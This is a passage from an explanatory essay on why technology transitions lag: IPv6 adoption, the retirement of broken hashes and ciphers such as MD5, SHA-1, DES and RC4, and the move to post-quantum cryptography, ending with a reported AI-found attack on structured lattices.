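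A former co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force, writing in HSToday, blames old systems, tight budgets, a shortage of skilled staff, incomplete products, caution and the lack of any penalty. Agencies also had most of these problems before 2000, and many missed the government's early target for date repairs. But they had to finish by 1 January 2000 because their systems would otherwise start to fail, whereas on 1 October 2025 an agency that had ignored IPv6 could keep using IPv4.

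### Whether the transition needs to finish

If the trend in APNIC's figures since 2020 continued, Huston calculated, every user would have IPv6 in late 2045. Google's figure rose by about 3.8 percentage points in the year to March 2026, and at that pace it would reach 100 percent in 2039. Both calculations are weak forecasts because they depend on the last users moving as readily as the earlier ones. In the United States, IPv6 use has barely grown since mid-2019.

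In 2022 Huston thought the end of the transition to IPv6 was getting closer, but by 2024 he doubted that the transition needed to finish at all. He argues that progress has been slow because the internet has changed in a way that makes unique addresses less important, "not because this industry is chronically short-sighted".

Huston argues that people now use the internet mostly to fetch material from large services, which keep copies close to them. A name such as example.com identifies the service, and a secure connection confirms that the service owns the name, so the address can change or be shared without anyone noticing. He asks why anyone should pay to give every device its own address again if the internet can run for thirty years without doing so.

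One reader replied, "It's *not* working," and argued that address sharing had made it hard for anything except the web to work well and had pushed people to depend on a few huge companies. Huston partly shared the frustration, but answered that nobody is in charge and that the internet results from many companies responding to what they think customers want.

That answer explains why the transition stalled, but it doesn't show that the result was good. In the early adopter's problem, every company can respond sensibly to its own costs and still end up worse off than if they had all moved together. The 2013 slides from APNIC blame the way registries handed out addresses without using prices. Companies therefore got no signal of the coming shortage while they still had time to prepare.

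APNIC argued in a 2026 article that fifty percent IPv6 adoption after so long is not a failure, because providers had invested heavily in IPv4 and reasonably wanted a return before replacing it. It also said that sharing IPv4 addresses is no simpler than the alternatives, which weakens the case for keeping them indefinitely.

The disagreement is about whether providers and users would have been better off if everyone had moved to IPv6 early. The low price of IPv4 addresses supports Huston, because companies would pay more if they badly needed them. But the price mostly reflects the needs of businesses that already work well with shared addresses. It doesn't account for services that nobody built because two ordinary devices couldn't easily connect to each other, and nobody knows how much those services would have been worth.

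Vought's memo calls running IPv4 and IPv6 together overly complex and unnecessary, and operators have to configure and secure both. A quick move to IPv6 or an early decision to stay with IPv4 and NAT would have avoided most of that work. Many operators have instead run both protocols for years, and will probably continue into the 2040s if the current trend holds.

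## The retirement of broken hash functions and ciphers

A broken cipher is easier to overlook than a shortage of IPv4 addresses because messages still arrive and passwords still work. But cryptographers have usually published warnings years before the first practical attack.

### Hashes, collisions and certificates

A hash function turns a message of any length into a number of fixed length, called its hash. MD5, which the cryptographer Ronald Rivest designed in 1991, produces a 128-bit hash. SHA-1, which the US government published in 1995, produces a 160-bit hash. A small change to the message should change the hash completely, so programs use the hash as a fingerprint of the message. *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* (Stevens, 2017) lists digital signatures and password storage among the uses of hash functions.

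A collision is a pair of different messages with the same hash. Collisions must exist, because there are infinitely many messages and only 2^n hashes of n bits. A hash function is safe for signatures only as long as nobody can find a collision. Someone who hashes k random messages gets about k²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^n. A match therefore becomes likely when k is around 2^(n/2), which is 2^64 for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1. Cryptographers call a hash function broken once somebody finds a much faster way to produce collisions, even if it is still too slow to carry out.

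A website certificate is a small file that links a site's name to the cryptographic key its server uses. A browser accepts a certificate signed by a certificate authority, a company that the browser's maker trusts. The authority signs the hash of the certificate, not the whole file. So if a criminal can make two certificates with the same hash, one for a site he owns and one for a bank, the authority's signature on the first is also valid on the second.

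### MD5 and the forged authority

In 1993 two cryptographers found a collision in MD5's central component, and in 1996 another cryptographer found a stronger one, according to the history in *RADIUS/UDP Considered Harmful* by Goldberg, Haller and colleagues. Both results relied on starting values that a real attacker can't choose, so neither was a collision in MD5 itself. Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues published a full collision in 2004.

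Their two colliding messages were gibberish, so people could still argue that the attack had no practical use. That became harder in 2007, when researchers introduced the chosen-prefix collision. The attacker picks two different meaningful beginnings, then calculates gibberish to add to each so that the hashes match. This first took the equivalent of one processor core running for 2,800 days. An improved version took 39 hours on the same measure, about 1,700 times less.

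In December 2008 researchers used the technique to forge a certificate authority. They ran calculations for 28 hours on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, then bought an ordinary website certificate from RapidSSL, a commercial authority that still signed with MD5. The signature was also valid on a second certificate, which let the researchers act as a certificate authority themselves. They could have impersonated any secure website, but they had set the forged certificate's expiry date in the past to prevent misuse.

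RapidSSL's owner stopped signing with MD5 on the day of the announcement. SHA-1 had been available for thirteen years, so the difficulty of switching can't explain the long delay.

In 2012 researchers discovered the spyware Flame on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate to make the software look like a Windows update. They exploited a Microsoft licensing service that was still signing with MD5 more than three years after the public demonstration. The Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens examined the forgery and found an unpublished form of chosen-prefix collision. Flame's makers evidently had their own cryptographers, so the first practical attack on MD5 may have come earlier than the first publicly known one.

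### RADIUS logins in 2024

MD5 was still protecting logins to routers and other network equipment in 2024. When an administrator logs in to a router, the router often has a central server check the password, using a protocol called RADIUS that dates from 1991. The server replies "accept" or "reject". To prevent forgery, it attaches an MD5 hash computed from the reply followed by a secret shared only by the server and the router.

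This is a poor use of MD5, even for a router with a long and random secret. Because of the way MD5 processes a message in blocks, two colliding messages A and B of the same length still collide after someone adds the same ending S to both:

if MD5(A) = MD5(B), then MD5(A + S) = MD5(B + S)

An attacker who can intercept the traffic enters a wrong password and calculates a "reject" and an "accept" with the same hash. He puts the extra data that the "reject" needs to produce this hash in a field of the router's request that the server has to copy into its answer. When the genuine "reject" arrives, he copies its hash into his forged "accept", and the router lets him in without his knowing the secret.

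The attacker has to finish before the router times out, usually after 30 to 60 seconds. Earlier published attacks took hours. Goldberg and colleagues got theirs under five minutes, mostly on machines seven to ten years old, and some of the products they tested had timeouts that long. They thought that renting more computing power than they had would cost about $50 an hour, and that purpose-built hardware could make the attack ten to a hundred times faster.

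The engineers responsible for RADIUS had discussed the problem for decades. DeKok (2026), in *A Review of RADIUS Security and Privacy*, traces the first concern about MD5 to a 1996 message on their mailing list. In 2000 the IETF, the internet's standards body, added a stronger check to the protocol but made it optional so that old equipment would keep working. In 2007 it suggested that servers could require the check. The only server Goldberg and colleagues knew to require it by default was OpenBSD's, from the same project that changed its clocks on a flag day.

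FreeRADIUS, the most widely used RADIUS server, didn't require the check by default either. Alan DeKok, who leads its development, writes that the attack would have been impossible if vendors had followed the 2007 suggestion. He also says compatibility is a significantly worse problem now than it was in 2000. Organizations that started their year 2000 repairs late could use cheaper tools and other people's fixes, but the delay in requiring this check added a quarter of a century of equipment that might not support it.

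Waiting had some justification, because an attacker needs a position inside the network or on the route between router and server. One organization with 80,000 members, whose administrators described their setup to the researchers, had a vulnerable login for remote workers. But its RADIUS traffic ran on a restricted part of the network, so an attack would have taken a lot of work. As late as 2023, DeKok called the absence of serious attacks "a testament to the design of RADIUS".

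Goldberg and colleagues think such an absence more likely means that few cryptographers have looked. They found surprisingly little academic work on RADIUS, considering how many networks depend on it. Criminals and intelligence agencies may have looked harder, and a victim might not find out about an attack. DeKok notes that in many cases the server would not detect an unauthorized user on the network.

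By the time the researchers published, 86 potentially affected vendors had received a warning, and every RADIUS product the researchers knew of had a fix that made the check introduced in 2000 compulsory. *RADIUS/UDP vulnerable to improved MD5 collision attack*, by Goldberg, Haller and colleagues, explains that the fix will take time to reach everyone because both ends have to change, and a server can't require the check from an old router that can't send it.

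The lasting fix is to send RADIUS traffic inside an encrypted connection. *Deprecating Insecure Practices in RADIUS* (DeKok, 2026), which would forbid sending it outside one, had a target date of January 2024 but was still a working draft in July 2026.

### SHA-1 and the browsers

In February 2005 Wang and two colleagues announced a way to find a SHA-1 collision in about 2^69 steps. An attacker without a shortcut would expect to need 2^80, so theirs was faster by a factor of

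2^80 ÷ 2^69 = 2^11 = 2,048

The attack still required about 590 billion billion steps. TechCrunch's *Security researchers announce first practical SHA-1 collision attack* (2017) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier calling it "just on the far edge of feasibility with current technology".

NIST, the US standards institute, advised against SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for new digital signatures at the end of 2013 (NIST, *Research Results on SHA-1 Collisions*, 2017). But its rules apply to federal agencies, and commercial certificate authorities kept signing with SHA-1.

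Browser makers could put pressure on every website. In 2014 Google announced that Chrome would phase out SHA-1 certificates (quoted in Tsai's *SHA-1 Collision*, 2017). Chrome first downgraded the padlock symbol for sites whose SHA-1 certificates would still be valid in 2017, and later showed stronger warnings, so site owners who had never heard of SHA-1 learned about it from their visitors. Browser makers and certificate authorities also agreed that the authorities would stop issuing SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2016.

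Mozilla found that the share of Firefox's secure connections using SHA-1 certificates fell from 3.5 percent in May 2016 to 0.8 percent that October. In January 2017, Chrome began rejecting the certificates altogether, and Firefox started to do the same for a growing share of its users.

On 23 February 2017, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues released the first public SHA-1 collision, two PDF files with different contents and the same hash (*Announcing the first SHA1 collision*, 2017). Their method was about 100,000 times faster than brute force, while the 2005 attack was 2,000 times faster. Better mathematics had therefore cut the work about fifty-fold in twelve years, and computing had also become much cheaper. Mozilla extended Firefox's block on SHA-1 certificates to all users the next day, and Microsoft's browsers began blocking them in May.

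In *CWI, Google announce first collision for Industry Security Standard SHA-1* (2017), Stevens says that "the deprecation by a large part of the industry has been too slow". For website certificates, though, the repair was just about in time. The forgers of 2008 had needed a chosen-prefix collision, which the PDF attack did not provide. Researchers first produced one for SHA-1 in January 2020, at a cost of about $75,000, more than two years after the main browsers had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates.

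### Companies that asked for more time

In October 2015 Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, proposed letting authorities issue SHA-1 certificates for another year because some of its big customers weren't ready. That same month Stevens and two colleagues estimated that a SHA-1 collision would cost only $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing, much less than experts had assumed. The proposal's supporters withdrew it. *Industry deprecation proved to be too slow*, a press release from Stevens's institute, CWI, lists the estimate as a warning.

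The ban on new SHA-1 certificates took effect in January 2016, and within weeks the payment processor Worldpay asked for an exception. About 10,000 of its card terminals accepted only SHA-1 certificates, and the company had failed to get enough of them before the ban. Worldpay needed the browser makers' permission because its servers used certificates from the same authorities as websites do, and browsers might reject all certificates from an authority that broke the rules. Mozilla agreed to let Symantec issue nine SHA-1 certificates for Worldpay.

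The browser makers then set up a procedure for such requests. A company had to explain publicly why it had missed the deadline and publish the exact contents of the certificates it wanted, so that cryptographers could check them for signs of a planned collision. The embarrassment of applying probably kept the number of exceptions down. Two other payment processors, TSYS and First Data, applied later in 2016.

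Companies could also keep using SHA-1 on their own private networks. Chrome had a setting for this, which Google removed in 2019.

### SHA-1 outside the web

Browser makers had no such influence over other uses of SHA-1. Git, which most software developers use to track their code, identifies every version of every file by its SHA-1 hash. Team Cinnamon's class report on the attack, *SHA-1 Collisions*, lists Git and the older program Subversion among the systems that used SHA-1 extensively in 2017. Within a day or so of the announcement, a developer added the two PDFs to the Subversion archive of WebKit, the software behind Apple's browser, and the archive stopped accepting changes.

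In 2017 Git's developers worked around the problem by switching to a version of SHA-1 that looks for traces of the known attacks and rejects suspicious files. They later added support for a stronger hash function, but most projects still use SHA-1. A project that switches has to convert its history, and the services it works with must support the new format too.

On 15 December 2022, NIST (2022) announced the end of 2030 as the final date for retiring SHA-1. After that, it will move any security product that still offers SHA-1 as an approved function to a historical list, which in practice discourages federal agencies from buying it. SIDN's *NIST fully retires the SHA-1 hash function* explains that the retirement also covers uses such as password hashing and confirming that a message came from someone who knows a shared key. SIDN, which runs the Dutch internet domain, advised domain owners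 to check whether SHA-1 still protected their entries in the domain name system.

Some of these uses are much less urgent than others. A collision lets an attacker swap one file for another under the same signature, but it doesn't help him guess a shared key. Even MD5 is still secure, as far as is publicly known, when used in HMAC, as it is in the stronger RADIUS check. It was therefore reasonable to refuse SHA-1 certificates in 2017 and allow other uses until 2030, although twenty-five years is a long time to take to retire a function that cryptographers broke in 2005.

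### DES and the $20 million machine

DES, the first US government standard cipher for business use, had a short key from the start. The National Bureau of Standards, the body that had kept two-digit years in 1967, adopted it in 1977 with a key of 56 bits. That allows

2^56 ≈ 7.2 × 10^16 keys

The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected the same year, estimating that a special machine costing about $20 million could try every key in a day. The bureau thought such a machine was impractical.

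In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for breaking the DES cipher for less than $250,000. It tried about 90 billion keys a second, enough to try every key in about nine days, and it won a public contest by finding a key in 56 hours. The price of breaking DES had fallen by a factor of about 80 since 1977.

Diffie and Hellman were right that the DES key was too short, but businesses still used DES for roughly two decades with no public break of this kind. That does not rule out an intelligence agency having built the $20 million machine in the meantime.

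Many owners then moved to triple DES, which runs DES three times with different keys. Banks could adopt it more easily than a new cipher because it reused their existing DES hardware and software. It fixed the short key, but it was slow and kept DES's small block size, which later caused another security problem. NIST approved a modern replacement, AES, in 2001 and withdrew DES in 2005, but allowed triple DES for new encryption until the end of 2023.

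Even plain DES lasted longer than that in some places. Microsoft included it in Windows 2000 so that other companies' products could log in to Windows networks, and turned it off by default in Windows 7. Khare (2025) announced in *Removal of DES in Kerberos for Windows Server and Client* that Microsoft would remove it from the newest versions in September 2025. Older versions keep it as an option. Microsoft knew of only one major use, with old versions of Java.

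### RC4 in Windows networks

Rivest also designed RC4, in 1987. It was a trade secret until someone leaked it in 1994. Researchers described weak keys the next year, and in 2001 they found a practical way to recover the key of a Wi-Fi network that used RC4. Its use on the web still grew after 2011, when experts recommended it as a workaround for BEAST, an attack that affected the main alternatives. By 2013 it protected about half of secure web traffic. The IETF banned it from secure web connections in 2015, and the main browsers dropped it in 2016.

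RC4 lasted another ten years as a default inside company networks. Windows networks use a protocol called Kerberos, which lets people log in once and then use many services. Microsoft made RC4 the default in Windows 2000, according to TechSpot. Microsoft's *Beyond RC4 for Windows authentication* notes that the stronger AES has been available since Windows Server 2008. Even so, servers went on accepting RC4 from any machine that requested it.

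The use of RC4 in Kerberos made an attack called Kerberoasting easier. Anyone with an ordinary account can request a ticket for a service, and part of the ticket is encrypted with a key made from the service account's password. An attacker saves the ticket and tries passwords on his own computer until one decrypts it. Kerberos makes the RC4 key with a single fast hash, but repeats the calculation thousands of times for an AES key. The attacker can therefore test guesses much faster with RC4, even though the attack doesn't break the cipher itself. A long random password defeats the attack with either cipher.

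Tim Medin, who devised the attack in 2014, expected owners to fix their systems within two years, making it useless. In 2025 he wrote that it still worked more often than it should, as quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's *Microsoft Is Finally Killing RC4* (2025).

In 2024 criminals hacked Ascension, a large American hospital group, disrupting its hospitals and stealing the data of 5.6 million patients. In a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, US senator Ron Wyden (2025) blamed the RC4 cipher. He wrote that a contractor had clicked on a malicious link, and that the hackers had then used Kerberoasting to take over administrators' accounts. His staff had urged Microsoft in July 2024 to warn its customers. That October, Microsoft announced that it was working on an update to disable RC4, but eleven months later it had not released one.

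Microsoft disputed Wyden's account of the breach. A spokesperson said in American Banker's *Wyden demands FTC probe Microsoft for cyber 'negligence'* (2025) that RC4 made up less than 0.1 percent of Microsoft's traffic, but that disabling it completely "would break many customer systems". Both statements can be true if the remaining use is concentrated in old machines that their owners can't do without. The small share doesn't make RC4 safe, because an attacker could request an RC4 ticket on a network where hardly anyone else uses RC4.

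Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026) describes how the company eventually stopped allowing RC4 by default. From January 2026, servers logged a warning when a login depended on RC4. From April, they blocked RC4 unless an administrator had specifically allowed it. Administrators could temporarily undo this change until the July update removed that option.

Microsoft has disabled RC4 by default but has not removed it. Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026) says administrators can still allow it for particular services, at their own risk. In January, Aftring (2026) wrote for Microsoft in *What is going on with RC4 in Kerberos?* that there were "no plans to remove RC4 from Windows", and invited customers who depended on it to write to a mailbox called "stillneedrc4".

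Comments under Aftring's post suggest who those customers are. One administrator had thousands of Linux login files that relied on RC4 and expected to need until the autumn or winter to replace them. Another asked about customers with critical applications on Windows Server 2003, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2015. For many other accounts, an administrator only has to reset the password, and Windows creates the AES keys automatically.

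Microsoft's new Kerberos default, AES-SHA1, uses SHA-1 to detect tampering. Collisions don't threaten this use, but NIST wants federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030, so they may have to change their Kerberos settings again within five years.

### Two more years for early TLS

The TLS protocol encrypts connections to websites. Cryptographers described a weakness in its first version, TLS 1.0, in 2002, and BEAST, a working attack that exploited it, followed in 2011. In April 2015 the council that writes the card networks' security rules told merchants to stop relying on "early TLS" by 30 June 2016.

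In December 2015 the council postponed the deadline to 30 June 2018. Its general manager said that the change was technically simple, but that merchants, processors and banks had run into business problems. For example, a shop that turned off the old version would lose customers whose phones or computers supported nothing newer. The council also exempted card terminals whose owners could show that no known attack worked on them.

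The extension probably did little harm, because BEAST was difficult to carry out and browser makers had already mitigated it by splitting the data differently. But after setting a firm date, the council gave two more years to everyone, including merchants who could easily have switched on time. With SHA-1, browser makers had instead kept the general deadline and made individual companies justify their exceptions.

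### Years between weakness and retirement

| Algorithm or protocol | First published weakness | Practical public attack | Official retirement | Last known significant use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DES | 1977 | 1998 | 2005 | Logins from old Java programs, 2025 |
| MD5 | 1993 | 2004 (collision), 2008 (forged authority) | 2011, for signatures | RADIUS, 2026 |
| RC4 | 1995 | 2001 (Wi-Fi) | 2015 for the web, 2018 for Kerberos | Windows networks, 2026 |
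| TLS 1.0 | 2002 | 2011 | 2021 | Exempted card terminals, after 2018 |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2017 | End of 2013 for US government signatures, end of 2030 for other uses | Git and Kerberos, 2026 |

Some of these dates are matters of judgment, especially in the second column, because cryptographers disagree about what counts as a weakness. Still, the first practical attack came 6 to 21 years after the first weakness, with a median of 11, which was long enough to replace an algorithm in most systems. Only SHA-1 had an official retirement date before its first practical attack, and that date applied only to signatures. The other algorithms' retirement dates came 7 to 14 years after the attacks.

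The table makes early weaknesses look more ominous than they are, because it includes only algorithms that somebody later broke. Cryptographers also publish weaknesses that never lead to a practical attack. Someone who replaced every algorithm at the first sign of trouble would do a lot of unnecessary work, although they would have been right to replace all five in the table.

### When gatekeepers can refuse

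Browser makers were unusually well placed to force sites to replace SHA-1. A handful of companies made nearly all the browsers people used, and they could release a new version within weeks. They could also measure how many sites still used SHA-1 before deciding when to stop accepting it. A site that browsers rejected lost visitors immediately, which was a stronger incentive than the monthly charges Visa had announced for banks before 2000.

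Certificates expire after a few years, so site owners had to get new ones anyway, and certificate authorities could sign the replacements with a better hash function. Much of the move away from SHA-1 therefore happened through routine renewal, just as much of the year 2038 problem was fixed through the move to 64-bit processors. Routers and hospital computers have no expiry date that forces their owners to replace them.

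RADIUS had no comparable gatekeeper. An administrator could set the server to refuse unprotected requests, but this would have locked the organization out of its own old routers, and for decades no known attack justified doing that. DeKok argues that organizations that insist on keeping insecure practices are "effectively offloading their costs onto everyone else", since other people's products must stay compatible with theirs.

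Microsoft could have refused RC4 connections because it controlled the servers. RC4's share of its traffic was below 0.8 percent, which was the share of connections using SHA-1 certificates a few months before Chrome stopped accepting them. The two percentages measure different things, but a lack of power can't explain why Microsoft took longer. A more likely reason is that refusing RC4 would have broken systems belonging to its own paying customers, while Google had no such relationship with most of the websites that Chrome blocked.

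Even browser makers sometimes back down when users still need a protocol they have blocked. Mozilla turned off TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in Firefox in March 2020, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic. It turned both versions back on because some government websites with information about the virus still needed them.

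## The move to quantum-resistant cryptography

MD5, SHA-1 and RC4 failed one at a time, and system owners could replace each with a stronger algorithm of the same kind. A large enough quantum computer would break nearly all the public-key cryptography in use until recently, and longer keys would not prevent this. As far as the public knows, nobody has built such a machine. Organizations are nevertheless switching to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, without knowing whether or when their deadline will come.

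### What Shor's algorithm does

In symmetric encryption, the sender and receiver share one secret key. Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate without sharing a secret first. Each person has a private key and a public key, and anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key will open (Mosca, 2015, *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World*). The private key also produces digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public key.

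All this is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. In RSA, the oldest widely used system, the public key contains a number N that is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. N has 617 digits in a typical RSA key, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor a number that large in a useful time.

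In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way for a quantum computer to do it. His method looks for a repeating pattern. Take N = 15 and choose a number that shares no factor with it, such as 7. Divide successive powers of 7 by 15, and the remainders are

7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, ...

The pattern repeats every four steps, so 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. Half of four is two, and 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48 and 50, which multiply to 7⁴ − 1. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest that 50 shares with 15 is 5, so 15 = 3 × 5. If the first choice gives no useful answer, the attacker tries another number.

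For a 617-digit N, the pattern can take so long to repeat that an ordinary computer would never reach the end. A quantum computer can work on a huge number of powers at once, but reading the machine gives only one result. Shor added a step that makes the possibilities interfere with each other like waves. The unhelpful ones mostly cancel out, and the result reveals the length of the pattern, which makes the remaining arithmetic easy.

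The same approach breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer system with shorter keys, as *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) notes. Symmetric ciphers are in much less danger. According to Mosca, doubling their key length is enough to protect them against the known quantum attacks.

### Recording now and decrypting later

When a browser connects to a bank, they use public-key cryptography to agree on a temporary symmetric key, then encrypt everything else with it. Someone who records the whole exchange can't read it today. If they keep the recording until they have a quantum computer, they can use Shor's algorithm on the opening messages to recover the temporary key and read the rest.

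A company that fixed its date fields in February 2000 had correct dates from then on, but a bank that changes its algorithms can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government and protects its secrets, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

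Most people's traffic is probably not worth decrypting, because an attacker has to store each recording and then spend time on a very expensive quantum computer to read it. He would presumably start with diplomats rather than shoppers. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), points out that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, whereas he doesn't much care whether somebody can read his Amazon purchase history by then.

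Signatures don't have this problem, because an attacker can't use a forgery retroactively. Owners have to replace them before a capable machine exists, but not decades before.

### Mosca's inequality

Mosca put the timing into a simple rule. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until a capable machine exists. The repair is already late if

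x + y > z

Suppose a law firm has to keep its messages secret for 10 years and needs 7 years to replace its encryption, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption will arrive in 12 years. The firm will finish five years before the computer arrives, but some messages will still be readable too soon, because 10 + 7 is more than 12. An attacker who records a message sent in year 6 can read it in year 12, although it has to stay secret until year 16. Everything the firm sends with the old encryption after year 2 can also be read before its 10 years are up. To avoid this, the firm would have to finish the change in two years.

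The rule treats the migration as a single event, so it overstates the risk for a firm that can move its most sensitive messages first. The result also depends heavily on x. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that health records need at least 25 to 50 years of secrecy and 2 to 5 years of migration, while national security data needs at least 25 to 75 years and 5 to 10 years. Even with the lowest of these estimates, the rule implies that migration is already late unless a capable machine is at least 27 years away for health records and 30 years away for national security data.

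Cryptocurrencies are closer to the opposite case. They use signatures to prove ownership, so x is roughly zero. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) modeled the migration of Bitcoin and Ethereum. If they started in 2026, they would finish around 2029 to 2031, well before a quantum computer that arrived in 2035. In the model, they ran into trouble only if they delayed the start until about 2033 and the quantum computer came early. Nobody is in charge of either network, so the study's greater concern is that users will fail to agree, rather than the technical work.

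### When nobody knows the date

The weak part of the rule is z, the time until practical quantum computers arrive. Around 2016, cryptographers' guesses ranged from less than ten years to more than a hundred. Bruce Schneier once expected the machines in 30 to 40 years, but he withdrew that estimate in August 2015 after the NSA began planning for them, and deferred to its expertise (Schneier (2015), in *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*). SMBlog says that predictions still vary widely on when they will arrive, "or even if".

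Somebody who doubts that they will arrive can't put a number on z, but can still put a probability on it. Suppose a skeptic gives a capable machine a 1 percent chance of arriving in any one year. The law firm's last vulnerable message has to stay secret until year 17, and the chance of a machine by then is

1 − 0.99^17 ≈ 16%

At 5 percent a year, it would be 58 percent. A 16 percent chance of exposure is a good reason to hurry when the data includes the names of informants, but even a 58 percent chance may not be when the data is old shopping lists. As with the year 2000 repairs, owners have to weigh their exposure against the cost of acting. Doubting that quantum computers are near therefore justifies delay for only some data.

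*Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of timing model that gave different advice. The models differed in how they represented the arrival of a quantum computer, how steeply they discounted the future, and whether they counted the harm when an attacker recorded a message or when he read it. The last two differences can change the answer a great deal. At a discount rate of 5 percent, $1 million of harm in twenty years counts as about $377,000 today. An organization that counts the loss when the message is recorded would use the full $1 million.

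*GAUGE* (2026) argues that any official deadline rests on an unstated assumption about when a quantum computer able to break current encryption will arrive. A message sent with that encryption in 2035 that must stay secret for 25 years is safe only if nobody has such a computer before 2060. The study considers a 2035 deadline defensible for short-lived data but too late for data that must stay secret for decades.

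### Thirty years to a standard

Organizations that replaced their cryptography early sometimes had to replace it again. In 2005 the NSA urged organizations to switch from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later it was worried about quantum computers, which would break both, and it advised those that had not yet switched to save their money for the next transition. Switching early did bring faster cryptography with shorter keys, but organizations that had ignored the original advice could now migrate once instead of twice.

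They also had nothing to switch to in 2015, because no post-quantum algorithm had been both standardized and carefully examined. NIST then ran an open competition that took years. Even Mosca, who was trying to raise the alarm, told organizations in 2015 to find out where they were vulnerable and prepare, and did not recommend an immediate overhaul.

NIST released the first three standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's discovery. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, ML-DSA is for signatures, and SLH-DSA is a second signature method that relies on hash functions. Governments have since set target dates for the switch. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order with separate dates for keys and signatures. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports an earlier deadline for national security systems.

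| Target | Who and what |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January 2027 | A deadline in the NSA's rules for US national security systems |
| 2030 | Keys in the US government's most important systems |
| End of 2030 | Highest-priority systems in the UK |
| 2031 | Signatures in the US government's most important systems |
| 2035 | All US agencies, and the end of the older public-key algorithms in NIST's plan |

NIST will soon publish a more aggressive timetable to replace its current date, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

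### Fast on the web, slower elsewhere

About 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, now uses ML-KEM, according to Martin (2026) in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave about the same figure for UK internet traffic. Adoption has been fast for a standard published in 2024, given that IPv6 took until 2026 to reach half of Google's users.

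The likely reason is that browser makers and the networks that deliver popular websites could change both ends of a connection with automatic updates, without users having to do anything. Each connection can also switch to the new method separately, and a server can still use the old one with a browser that doesn't support it. An early adopter therefore benefits as soon as the other end of any connection has changed, which was not true of IPv6.

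The 70 percent covers only key agreement. A connection can use ML-KEM and still depend on an RSA or elliptic-curve certificate to prove the website is genuine. Engineers deliberately left certificates for later, because a signature forged in the future can't compromise a connection made today. Signatures are also harder to replace. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation* projects that replacing them will take longer than replacing key agreement, and its estimates allow for industrial equipment that stays in service for 10 to 20 years or more.

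Target dates for government systems are poor evidence of progress, as the IPv6 targets showed. Missing the targets for quantum-resistant cryptography could do more harm, because an agency may lose secrets without ever finding out.

### An attack on the replacement

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An unreleased version of its AI model Claude had found the results. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, someone with the private key can easily find the grid point nearest to a given position, while everyone else faces an extremely long search. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the keys smaller but give an attacker something to exploit.

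One of the papers describes a quantum attack that takes "quasi-polynomial" time on some structured lattices. In simplified form, the work grows like n^(log n) rather than 2^n, where n is the size of the structured part. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises 2^n from 2^256 to 2^512, but it raises n^(log n), with logarithms to base 2, only from 2^64 to 2^81. Enlarging the structured part therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had thought.

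These figures leave out enormous extra factors in the real attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers that saw the results before publication, estimated that 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break even the smallest version of ML-KEM. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". The older attacks need vastly less computation, and even they are far beyond anyone's reach. ML-KEM also gets its higher security levels by adding more structured parts, not by enlarging n, so the simplified comparison doesn't apply directly.

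Still, the panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon. It isn't clear whether the improvements will ever reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems, and the panel thought the findings as a whole were meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices.

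CIRG advised organizations to keep migrating, because the systems they would otherwise rely on can be broken with far fewer quantum resources. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that Britain's NCSC told organizations to stay on the existing timetable. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans.

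On this evidence, an organization that switched to ML-KEM in 2024 was right to do so, but it may have to switch again later. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) raises a more general objection. The new algorithms have had much less study than RSA, so he expects AI to find more weaknesses in them than in the old ones. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, is more hopeful about the same results. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), he says the results should give people confidence that AI companies are examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this is the best attack the companies found. This is decent evidence about what today's models can find, but it is weaker evidence about future models.

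### Unpublished weaknesses in older algorithms

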